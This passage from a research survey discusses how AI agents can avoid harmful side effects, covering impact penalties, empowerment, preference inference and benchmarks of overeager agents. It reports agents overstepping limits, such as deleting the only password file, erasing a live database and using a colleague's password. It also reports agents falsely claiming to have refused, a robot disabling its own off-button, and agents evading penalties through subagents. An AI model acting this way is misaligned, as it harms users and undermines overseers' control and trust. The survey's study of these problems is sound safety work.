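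The case for a conflict among all three is clearest when two actions are physically alike but people care about only one of them, as with the buckets of ordinary and special water. Shah gave an example from the game of Go. If people had valued human superiority at games highly enough, building AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values would treat AlphaGo the same way in that world as in ours.

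No objective measure can be both safe and fully useful for every possible set of values. For any useful action, some possible set of values would make it a catastrophe. An objective measure gives the action the same penalty under those values as under ours. So if it permits the action, it is unsafe for people with those values, and if it forbids the action, it is less useful to us.

Designers, however, only need a measure that works for the values people actually have. Turner made a similar argument in reply, saying that people can switch off a program that beats them at Go, and that human goals aren't the kind that a single defeat ruins forever. Real catastrophes, unlike harmless events, destroy the ability to achieve many different goals. He also warned that it is easy to mistake "I don't see how to do it" for "it can't be done". Shah acknowledged that he hadn't proved his claim or made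 a strong enough case that everyone should believe it.

So Shah's claim is a conjecture. It is well supported for ordinary side effects, because whether a scratch matters more than a vase depends on what people care about, and the measures in this field keep getting such comparisons wrong. The support is weaker for catastrophes, which tend to be large changes under nearly any description of the world. But a measure that prevents only catastrophes has limited use. Another participant in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* pointed out that people couldn't safely use such an AI for everyday purposes like inventing a better widget, because it might still do a lot of lesser damage. They would have to save it for work important enough to justify that risk, such as making a catastrophe less likely.

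Usefulness may also require large effects. Paul Christiano objected that people want AI to help them manage a rapidly changing world, and that it is hard to say in what sense the outcomes they fear would have a higher impact than this help. Schimpf and Fluri argue that an aligned AI may even have to take drastic action to stop a dangerous one, for example by melting the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI systems run. They conclude that a penalty must not prevent every high-impact action, and that none of the three main measures can distinguish good high-impact actions from bad ones. Designers can use the task reward to exempt good actions, but only those they have thought of, so they face the enumeration problem again and must list benefits instead of harms.

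Krakovna accepts most of Shah's conclusion but doesn't think objectivity matters much in itself. She cares whether an impact measure is easier to design than a full account of human values. She also told AXRP that a reward function with a separate part for low impact might be easier for people to inspect.

Naiff and Goel likewise think that a measure of impact has to derive from human values. They give several reasons why it might still be easier to learn than the values themselves:

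- It has to be accurate mainly for low-impact actions. Once an action is clearly over the limit, it matters little by how much.
- Mistakes in one direction are fairly safe. An agent that overestimates its impact does less than it could, but it doesn't do extra harm.
- Disagreements have a cautious solution, which is to use the highest estimate. If one person rates an action's impact at 0.1 and another at 0.9, the agent can treat it as 0.9.

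The last of these would be hard to apply to a large population, since almost any action is a serious matter to somebody.

### Fewer choices with wider consequences

All three reviews find that impact penalties are not ready, but none rejects them. Lindner and colleagues find unsolved problems in the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight, but call the approach promising. Naiff and Goel consider it a promising path to safe AI, at least in the medium term, but warn that researchers have trouble even defining low impact. Schimpf and Fluri are the most critical. They require guarantees before an agent first acts in the real world, the ability to cope with uncertainty and chaos, and room for beneficial high-impact actions. They conclude that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward each fall short of all three requirements. They ran no experiments and concede that the lack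 of guarantees is in a sense a problem for all of machine learning.

How much work designers would save by avoiding a list depends largely on how hard it is to find a suitable description of the world. In the 2019 discussion, Daniel Filan suspected that the description would have to be very close to the one people use when they judge how good a situation is. Finding it might take as much human input as teaching the agent people's values, in which case designers could teach the values instead and drop the penalty. He called this more of an impression than a belief. Another participant, Vaniver, agreed that the description has to reflect human values, but saw providing it as a different way to convey them. Instead of asking people which of two situations is better, designers could ask how different the two are.

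That seems to be an easier question, because an owner can say that nine heaps of broken pieces count as the same outcome without knowing what the vase is worth to her. Much of the description can come from cameras or a learned model, whereas a list of what matters has to come from people. If she buys a thousand more ornaments, the list needs a thousand more entries, but the default action, the unit and the weight may not need to change.

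But a mistake in one of these few choices can do much more damage than leaving the vase off a list, which exposes only the vase. Choosing the wrong default action for a car, for example, leaves everything in the car unprotected.

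## Should the agent preserve its own abilities or other people's?

Suppose the parcel robot leaves the room while the recipient is still inside, and locks the door behind it with a code. The robot can unlock the door at any time, so it can still reach all eight states of the room, and undiscounted relative reachability gives no penalty. The recipient doesn't know the code. If we apply the same formula to the states she can reach, she has lost the four with the door open, and the penalty is 0.5, the same as for a broken vase.

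The two measures can also differ in the other direction. If she can glue the vase back together and the robot can't, breaking it has a penalty of 0.5 when we count the robot's abilities and none when we count hers.

Relative reachability, the future-task reward and AUP all measure what the agent could still do. If people have much the same abilities as the agent, or can get it to act for them, this is a fair substitute for measuring what they could still do. Turner and colleagues had the second case in mind. Designers who correct a factory robot and send it out again need only the robot's abilities, because they work through it. Even the locked door does little harm if the recipient can call the robot back and it obeys her, but most of the people a robot meets can't give it orders.

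Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, point out a subtler failure, in which a state stays reachable only because somebody else brings it about. If the robot disconnected a lamp's switch and turned the lamp on and off on a schedule, both states would remain reachable. A measure based on reachable states would therefore register no loss, even though the recipient could no longer control the lamp.

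### An agent that builds another agent

Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a loophole in agent-centred measures. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could do, so an agent might build a second agent to do the work while keeping its own measured abilities the same. The second agent could become very capable without adding much to the penalty. Armstrong adds that building another agent is only the clearest example. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can also keep its measured abilities down, so limiting what it *could* do becomes a much weaker way to limit what it *does*.

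Counting the second agent's abilities as well would require a way to recognize a second agent. Armstrong doubts there is a clear way to do this, since a machine that can only roll straight ahead is hard to tell apart from a boulder.

He thought the loophole hurt AUP more than relative reachability. AUP is meant to stop an agent from gaining power, but a second agent can gain the power instead. Relative reachability is meant to preserve the agent's ability to reach many states, and building a helper doesn't hide a loss of that ability.

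Commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One compared it to a child breaking a vase, where the parents' responsibility depends on the child's age and much else, and expected a robust measure to need similar detail about its surroundings. Another replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. The best evidence that simple measures work comes from SafeLife, but agents there had no opportunity to build other agents, so it doesn't settle the question.

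As a fix, Turner proposed penalizing the agent for becoming better able to do its own task, since that is why it would build a helper. Armstrong answered that once the helper exists, the first agent can avoid further penalties by doing nothing.

Measuring people's abilities would close part of the gap. The recipient would lose control of the lamp even if a second robot disconnected the switch, so the first robot would have a reason not to build the second, provided it could foresee the result.

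### Rewarding the agent for what others can still achieve

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, designed a reward along these lines. In their basic version, the agent finishes its task and then others act in the world it has left behind. The agent's reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

$$\alpha_1\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

where the second term applies only if s′ ends the agent's task. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward that somebody else can expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> set how much the agent's own reward and other people's count. Without discounting, the simplest version of the future-task reward is the special case in which every V belongs to the agent itself.

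They tested this in a small grid world based on the game Minecraft. Two agents each have to build a box, which takes wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Each step carries a penalty of 1. With α<sub>2</sub> at zero, the first agent leaves with the key, so the second can't build anything. With a small positive α<sub>2</sub>, it returns the key on its way out. At higher values, it also carries extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent, even though the second agent could have fetched them in the same number of steps or fewer.

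In another version both agents act at once, and the first receives a share α<sub>2</sub> of the second's reward:

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so it is worthwhile once α<sub>2</sub> is above 1/90. Letting the second agent use the key first leaves the first agent 8 worse off and the second 8 better off, so it is worthwhile only if α<sub>2</sub> is above 1, and it doesn't change the total. In this example, a very small weight on the second agent is enough to prevent nearly all the harm.

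Another experiment separates the agent's abilities from other people's most clearly. The agent can enter every area, but the five others who will need a key later can enter only some. The agent can leave the key in a nearby room that two of them can enter, a second room that four can enter, or a distant common area open to all. A measure of the agent's own abilities would hardly distinguish the three, since the agent can fetch the key from any of them. When its reward included the share of the others who could still use the key, the agent chose the first room when α<sub>2</sub> was 1, the second when it was 5, and the common area when it was 25.

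To preserve other people's abilities, the agent needs a set of value functions for them and the probability of each, though it doesn't need to know who they are or how many there are. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the other agents first and took the value functions from them. In the key experiment, they specified which places each of the five agents could use. They suggest that a real agent might learn this information by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they didn't try it.

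The enumeration problem can therefore recur through V. If the value functions leave out the recipient's interest in her vase, the agent has no reason to spare it.

### Empowerment, and the options it can't tell apart

Designers could have the agent preserve people's influence over future states in general, which would avoid having to specify what people want. *Empowerment* measures this influence as the largest mutual information between a person's actions and later states that any way of choosing the actions could produce. If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can choose between. Someone who can bring about any of the parcel room's eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits. Breaking the vase leaves only four reachable states, which reduces empowerment to 2 bits.

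Krakovna and colleagues objected that empowerment counts options but ignores which ones they are. If an agent replaced a dish of sushi with a vase that the conveyor belt would then destroy, its empowerment could stay the same. If the parcel robot breaks the vase and fits a second lamp, the recipient can still choose between eight states, so their empowerment is still 3 bits. Krakovna and colleagues also expected an agent that maximizes its own empowerment to interfere with changes that would otherwise happen, and they didn't see how to define a version that avoids this.

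A related problem affects an assistant that maximizes someone else's empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that such an assistant can prefer an interface with a great deal of useless influence to one that lets the person attain every goal they might have. For example, it would give someone a panel that can show a million patterns of light (about 20 bits) rather than one with eight buttons for the eight things she might want (3 bits). In random simulated worlds, empowerment and the measures based on goals agreed on the best state only about half the time, even when the researchers had excluded the failures they identified.

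Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put goals back in without asking which ones people actually have. For each possible goal g, they estimate C, the discounted probability that person h would attain g if they pursued it. The person's power is then

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

with ζ above 1, and preferably 2, so that reliable options count for more. Two goals that someone can certainly attain give 1 bit. Four goals with an even chance each give 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1.

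The AI needs a set of possible goals and a model of how people behave when they pursue each one, including their mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot sensibly asks for one confirmation before it acts. But in another, the robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. AUP penalizes an agent for increasing its own chance of survival, whereas an agent that protects people's power can treat its survival as part of that power. Heitzig and Potham present theoretical results and call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

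Krakovna's objection also applies to their formula. It depends on how many goals someone can attain and how reliably, so gaining one goal cancels out losing another. A variant in *Be Considerate* does better by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s<sub>0</sub>), where s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state. The second lamp's benefit to someone else then can't offset the loss to anyone who wanted the vase. But the variant uses the starting-state baseline, so it encourages interference. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues left other baselines to future work.

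### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that aims to empower its user can be useful without guessing what the user wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea to coding assistants. The method trains an assistant to write the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and then stop. The assistant fills in the routine code and leaves the design decisions to the person.

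Yang and colleagues tested what happens to somebody the assistant isn't trying to help. Their 5-by-5 grids contained a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that could block the way. They trained assistants either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, then measured whether the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. This is the share of layouts in which the bystander did:

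| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there. The percentages are hard to translate into harm because they compare the assistant with a random one, which would sometimes have freed the bystander by luck. But the pattern resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about unmentioned attributes, since the objective includes only the user's abilities and the assistant reduces the bystander's.

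Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective increased that empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. This change also significantly reduced the user's reward.

### Protecting a person's original aims and future

A measure of abilities can miss a change in what somebody wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with AI assistants, gives the example of an assistant that pressures a user, without their noticing, into deciding that economic needs should override environmental protection, or the reverse. The user may still be able to do everything they could before.

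Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, therefore measures losses against the person's original aims. The setting is an AI that only gives advice, which its user follows more and more automatically. The index is the value the user could first have attained alone, judged by those original aims, minus the value they can attain now. It has three parts:

- *Displacement* is how much worse the user could now do alone, because of where past advice has led.
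- *Channel loss* is how much less they can guarantee whatever the AI advises, because they now follow it by habit.
- *A credit* is subtracted for the help that the AI actually gives.

Suppose a user could at first have attained 10 alone and could now attain only 8. Because of habit, they can guarantee only 5, but the AI's actual advice brings them to 6. The index is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, which is 10 − 6.

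In a worked example, Oberman rewards the AI for approval, which rises as the user comes to rely on the AI. The AI's best policy builds up this reliance if its memory is wiped every 16 rounds, but never does if it is wiped every 15. Limiting how much the user can come to follow advice caps the channel loss but doesn't undo displacement. The index also leaves out skills that fade with disuse, and the model doesn't cover changes in the user's aims.

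Oberman can also compare two situations without knowing anyone's aims, by checking whether one is at least as good as the other for every possible aim. But this leaves many pairs unranked, including the vase and the second lamp. Reducing the index to a single number requires the person's utility function, which designers couldn't write down.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), named after Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should have something like maternal instincts, describes an agent that protects a recipient's future using a short list of harms. In the simulated world, people become thirsty and need clean water within two steps. The agent can bring water, replace poisoned water or do a task of its own. It rates each action by the lowest limit on harm to the recipient that it could still guarantee afterwards. A veto blocks poorly rated actions, however much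 reward they would bring.

If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, an agent that spends one step on its own task harms nobody immediately, but it can then only give the person poison or leave them thirsty. Spending the step that way is therefore rated 0.2 out of 1, while replacing the water is rated 1. In a test that combined water requests with choosing what to say, the protected agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. An agent that considered only immediate harm let people go thirsty when it could have prevented it.

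The designers must decide in advance what counts as harm, here poisoning someone or failing to bring water in time. The agent also needs a reliable source of information about the recipient's condition. It would protect a thirsty person but still break that person's vase, because the definition of harm doesn't include breaking a vase.

### Is a list of people shorter than a list of attributes?

Designers can refer to "everyone affected" without naming anyone, just as a "do not touch" sign can cover every object in a room without listing them. In Balogh's experiments, an agent that had learned the names of two people failed with a third person in between a quarter and a third of cases. An agent that instead used roles, such as whether somebody was waiting and how long they had left, learned with two people and worked unchanged with 128, still using 27 roles.

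But designers still have to decide who belongs to "everyone". Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over who counts as human and how to treat populations that change. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also want agents to consider things such as waterways and the climate, and somebody would have to write "value functions" for these. Yang and colleagues note that an assistant may not know what actions each bystander can take, which it needs to know to measure what that bystander has lost.

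The people on the list also need weights. In one of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' examples, a shortcut crosses someone's garden. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, the agent builds a fence at a cost of 50, and a third person then has to take the long way too. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power gives the least powerful special protection, but someone has to choose its parameter. At one setting, nothing that three people gain can make up for a fourth losing their last bit of choice, and at a higher setting, nothing that a thousand people gain can make up for that loss.

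A list of the people whose abilities the agent should preserve is shorter than a list of everything people care about, and a general rule can supply most of it. However, an omission is worse because it leaves a person unprotected.

Measuring people's abilities also misses some things they care about. If a robot fells an ancient tree in a forest that nobody will visit again, no person loses the ability to do anything. A measure of the robot's own relative reachability would count the loss, because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the tree is standing. Designers who want to protect both the tree and the person behind the locked door may need both kinds of measure.

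## Can the agent work out for itself what belongs on the list?

In 2019 slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, Krakovna asked whether measuring side effects is useful at all, or whether an agent can just learn from people to avoid them. With learning, there would still be a list of things to protect, but the designers would not have to write it. The agent might fill in the list by asking questions, studying how people have left their surroundings, accepting corrections, or drawing on what people have written.

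### Choosing which questions to ask

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of the agent's world into *free* features, which the agent may change, *locked* features, which it must not change, and *unknown* features, which it treats as locked until somebody gives permission. Avoiding changes to unknown features can force a robot to take very long routes, so it has a reason to ask, but people don't want to answer a question about every object in a building.

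In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. The robot works out its best plan for every possible set of answers and ignores any feature that none of these plans would change. That eliminates a third box and another door, leaving four features worth asking about.

If the person will answer questions about only k features, the robot picks the set Q with the smallest *maximum regret*:

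$$MR(Q) = \max_{Q',\,C}\big[u(Q', C) - u(Q, C)\big]$$

The robot doesn't know C, the set of unknown features that the person doesn't mind changing. u(Q, C) is the value of the robot's best plan after asking about Q, when the only unknown features it may change are those in both Q and C. Maximum regret is the most the robot could lose by asking about Q instead of another set of the same size.

Suppose the parcel robot may ask about one thing. Its safe route takes ten steps, a route that leaves the door open takes seven, and a route that breaks the vase takes four. No route changes the lamp, so the robot ignores it. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door must stay shut but the owner wouldn't have minded losing the vase. The robot then takes ten steps when it could have taken four, a regret of 6. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the vase must stay intact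 but the owner wouldn't have minded the door being left open. The robot then takes ten steps when it could have taken seven, a regret of 3. So it asks whether it may break the vase.

The owner might find this question strange, but the robot chooses questions by how much an answer could save, regardless of how likely that answer is. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that included probabilities, and found that asking rarely helped when the person was very likely to refuse.

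The test used a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets, in 1,500 random layouts. The algorithm found a best set of questions in every case and was faster than checking every set. A greedy method did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell behind as that number grew. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, which allows 210 possible sets.

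In this test the robot always had some safe route to fall back on. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that starts without one and must find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Here the robot does start with a probability that each feature is free. Suppose both of its routes cross carpet 1, and then one crosses carpet 2 and the other carpet 3. Carpet 1 has a 50% chance of being free and the others 60%. Starting with carpet 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal there rules out both routes. Starting with carpet 2 or 3, the more obvious choice because a yes is likelier, takes 2.24. In random grids with up to 14 carpets, two quick rules based on this idea needed almost as few questions as the exact solution, which took about 41 seconds to compute each question.

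In both papers, the robot starts with a description of the world that already includes carpets and boxes, and the person understands that description. The person then only has to say yes or no, which is much easier than writing a list. But a more detailed description makes this harder. If switching on the lamp changes 500 patches of wall, a robot that may ask about only four features can never get permission to switch it on. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features that are sure to have the same status, so that one question covers them all, but the robot then has to know which features belong together.

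### The vase that nobody broke

A robot can learn some of what its owner wants from the owner's past behaviour, without asking. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually been living in a place for some time before a robot arrives, so the condition of the place already reflects what they want. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

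This evidence can be strong. Suppose the owner has crossed the parcel room ten times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would have had a 50% chance of walking into it each time. The vase would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving an indifferent owner, and would almost always survive a careful one. A robot that initially thought the two equally likely, and then found the vase intact, should be about 99.9% sure that she is careful.

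Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for whole reward functions. It assumes that the person usually acted on her preferences, considers everything she could have done before the robot arrived, and searches for the reward function that makes the present state most likely. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the one its designers specified.

They compared the algorithm with three alternatives in small grid worlds. In the first world, a vase is in the robot's way. The second also has a toy train running on a track, and the train breaks if the robot steps on it. In the third, the designers specify no task, but there are apple trees and a basket with two apples in it. In the fourth, the train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery, and the designers' reward either includes or omits keeping it running. In the last, the vase is in the robot's way but was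 never in the owner's way.

| Method | Vase | Train | Apples | Battery, full reward | Battery, partial reward | Vase off the owner's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Penalty for any change from the start | pass | fail | fail | if the weight is small | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | if the weight is small | fail | pass |
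| Inference from the starting state | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The agent that avoided all change immediately broke the train so that it would stay in the same place. The agent that inferred the owner's preferences learned that trains and vases should stay whole and that the train's position didn't matter. In the battery world, it inferred that the owner wanted the train to run, because one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running.

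Inference has the best record in the table, but its lead comes from the apples and the batteries, where the robot has to do something useful that nobody asked for, which impact penalties were never meant to achieve. In the three worlds where the robot could break something, relative reachability passed every time and inference failed once. Shah and colleagues also doubt that picking unrequested apples is always desirable, since the robot may do the task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

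The method fails on the last vase because a vase that nobody walks near survives whether or not the owner cares about it, so its survival is no evidence of her preferences. The robot did avoid this vase when the researchers didn't tell it where the owner had started, because it then considered starting points from which she would have had to walk around it. But that doesn't help with things that people have never had to protect. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did nothing to put there. The same is true of the ancient tree in a forest that nobody visits.

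People also leave things in a state they don't like. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess is weak evidence of how clean he wants the room to be.

The 2019 algorithm also relied on a list of features that the researchers had written by hand, such as the number of broken vases, and the agent worked out only how much each one mattered. The 2021 paper replaces these with features that an autoencoder learns, as in the SafeLife experiments. A large world has too many possible pasts to check, so the new algorithm, Deep RLSP, also trains networks to run the simulation backwards from the present and uses them to sample likely pasts.

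Deep RLSP reproduced some behaviour from very little evidence. Given a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance in much the same way, though less steadily. Given ten snapshots of the cheetah running forwards, it scored 6,917, against 13,236 for an agent trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which rewarded states whose learned features resembled those in the snapshots, did better at running backwards (12,829 against Deep RLSP's 7,917) but couldn't imitate balancing at all.

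None of this shows that learned features can protect a vase. When the researchers returned to the 2019 grid worlds, they used the handwritten features again, because they didn't expect a network to learn the right ones there. In the vase world, for instance, nothing distinguishes the squares with doors from any other squares.

### Corrections and permissions

An agent can also learn from people's reactions to what it does. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes an agent that starts with no knowledge of its side effects and learns a penalty for them from feedback. It puts its task first, but the designers give it some *slack*, an amount of task reward it may give up to avoid side effects. If the best route takes ten steps and the slack is two, the robot will take a twelve-step detour around a rug but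 not a thirteen-step one. Weld and Etzioni's software agent had the opposite priorities and would have refused the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that their version is unsuitable where side effects could be dangerous.

Feedback is useful for problems that appear only after a product is in people's homes. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and sucked it in. Another, in Florida, ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house. An owner could explain what went wrong in either case, but only afterwards. Feedback can also be biased or late, and it takes up people's time. The agent may also not describe the world in the terms people use. For example, it may record a scratch on the wall but not that anyone minds it.

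*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) adds a second remedy, which is to reshape the surroundings. If a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, for example, rolling up the rug would protect it without the robot having to learn anything.

In Turner's whitelisting, which predates AUP, people show the agent which changes are allowed. The agent estimates how likely each object it sees is to belong to each type. If its confidence that an object is a vase falls from 90% to 10%, it gets a penalty for the difference, unless the change from a vase to whatever the object has become is on the list of allowed changes. In 100 random grid-world levels, an ordinary agent broke more than 80 objects. The whitelisting agent broke almost none, but it failed to finish up to ten of the levels when its perception was poor.

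However, whitelisting detects only changes of type. An agent that erases a hard drive with a strong magnet receives no penalty, since the drive is still a hard drive. Whitelisting also encourages interference, as the starting-state baseline does.

### Models that have read about vases

People have already written down much of what a robot would have to ask or infer. Language models learn to predict enormous amounts of human text, so they contain information about what people value, such as their vases. Designers might be able to use that information as the list.

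In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) used a language model to fill in what instructions to a robot leave out. The model suggested plausible conditions and intermediate steps, which they translated into the formal language of a planning program. They then ran the plans in simulation. With the suggestions, the planner produced more valid plans and completed more tasks. This shows that a model can supply unstated conditions for success, but conditions that protect things unrelated to the task may be harder for it to suggest.

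A model may also fail to apply a fact it has learned when the prompt doesn't mention it. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tests for this with questions such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash five minutes away to get a car washed, without mentioning that the car has to be there. In a matching question, the errand is to pick up a gift card from the car wash, so walking is the right answer. For household robots, *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) separates a model's ability to predict an action's dangerous effects from its tendency to refuse a command.

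The most direct evidence comes from agents that write and run software. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, note that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to infer this from context. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four products they tested deleted the passwords.

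To test how well agents infer such limits, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one spelled out what the user had agreed to. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three models. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent exceeded those limits.

| Model | Limits spelled out | Limits left out |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0% | 17.1% |
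| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The agents mostly respected stated limits, so they still needed someone to write the list. The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. In a broader set of 500 scenarios that also varied the wording, the files and the traps, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged were acceptable, all in one type of scenario.

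The software around the model made a larger difference. In the broader set, Sonnet 4.6 went out of bounds in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, run with its permission checks switched off, but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The model's knowledge was the same in both, and OpenHands completed slightly more tasks across the three models.

Qu and colleagues also mention a real case from 2026. During a migration, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running on a Claude model, erased the live database of a company called PocketOS. This also erased the backup, which was on the same storage volume. No step required a person to confirm the deletion. The model had very likely read that one shouldn't delete a live database without asking.

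### Rules for cases that nobody has listed

If a model doesn't apply what it knows unprompted, designers can give it a general instruction, like the sign that says not to touch anything in the room. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested one such instruction on 11 models, telling them to ask for clarification instead of guessing if a request was ambiguous. The researchers gave the models 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. For each task, they defined which changes the user had authorized, then compared these with every change the agent made.

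The agents made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. On the ambiguous tasks, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite the instruction. For example, if Alice had sent two emails with the same subject, an agent asked to forward "Alice's email" might just pick one. The rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models met the user's goal about equally often.

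An unauthorized change may be harmless. The benchmark counts an unrequested comment on a related ticket as unauthorized, though some users would welcome it. Only half the runs with an unauthorized change had an effect outside the organization. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the benchmark about what was authorized, but thought the agent needed to ask a question on only 10 of 13 ambiguous tasks.

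A stricter policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. An agent that asks before every change would make no unauthorized changes but would be of little use. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method tries to solve this problem by choosing questions well. It needs a probability that each feature is free, which a language model could probably supply.

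Other results suggest that agents won't learn when to hold back just by becoming more capable. *AgentAbstain* (2026) used paired tasks to test whether agents know when not to act. The best of 17 models scored 59.5% and 13 scored below 50%, and a model's score had little to do with how well it completed tasks. Some agents took an irreversible action first and then claimed to have refused. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small models on examples of mistakes, and none of them learned to ask which contact a user meant. Its researchers suspect that agents need to see examples of good questions.

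Specific prohibitions seem to work better. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each off partway and had another model continue it in the user's role. They did this with three recent models in three situations:

- The user only asks questions, so the agent has no reason to change anything.
- The agent's password fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file.
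- The agent needs to edit a file that somebody has locked.

Most of the 900 continuations were harmless, and the average overeagerness score was about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Kimi K3 treated questions as requests for changes about twice as often as the next model, GPT-5.6 Terra was the most likely to get around the locked file, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use the colleague's password. When the project's standing instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did it.

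The office and coding experiments used different models and tasks, so they can be compared only loosely. A plausible reason for the difference in results is that a locked file produces an error message that matches the prohibition, whereas an agent has to notice that a request is ambiguous before an instruction about ambiguity can help. A general rule saves the designers from listing the cases, but the agent still has to recognize each one.

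### When the agent's knowledge is wrong

The methods differ most in what happens when the agent is ignorant or mistaken.

| Method | What people supply | What it misses | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Answers about described features | Anything the description omits | Avoids harmless changes until someone permits them |
| Starting state | A home they have lived in | Things they never had to protect | Pursues a preference that nobody has |
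| Feedback | Corrections | Harm that nobody has noticed | Does the damage at least once |
| Whitelist | Examples of allowed changes | Changes that leave an object's type the same | Refuses useful work |
| Language model | Text and written rules | Cases it doesn't recognize | Acts on a wrong guess |
| Reachability or AUP | A description, a default action and a weight | Which losses people mind | Protects a scratch-free floor as much as a vase |

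An agent that learns what people want can cause harm that an agent with only an impact penalty would have no reason to cause. In the battery world, the agent concluded that the owner wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, since she had used one up. The evidence fits both conclusions almost equally well. The second conclusion did no harm in that small world, but a robot with access to a rubbish bin would have had a reason to throw the spare batteries away. A relative reachability penalty would have discouraged this, because the robot couldn't get the batteries back.

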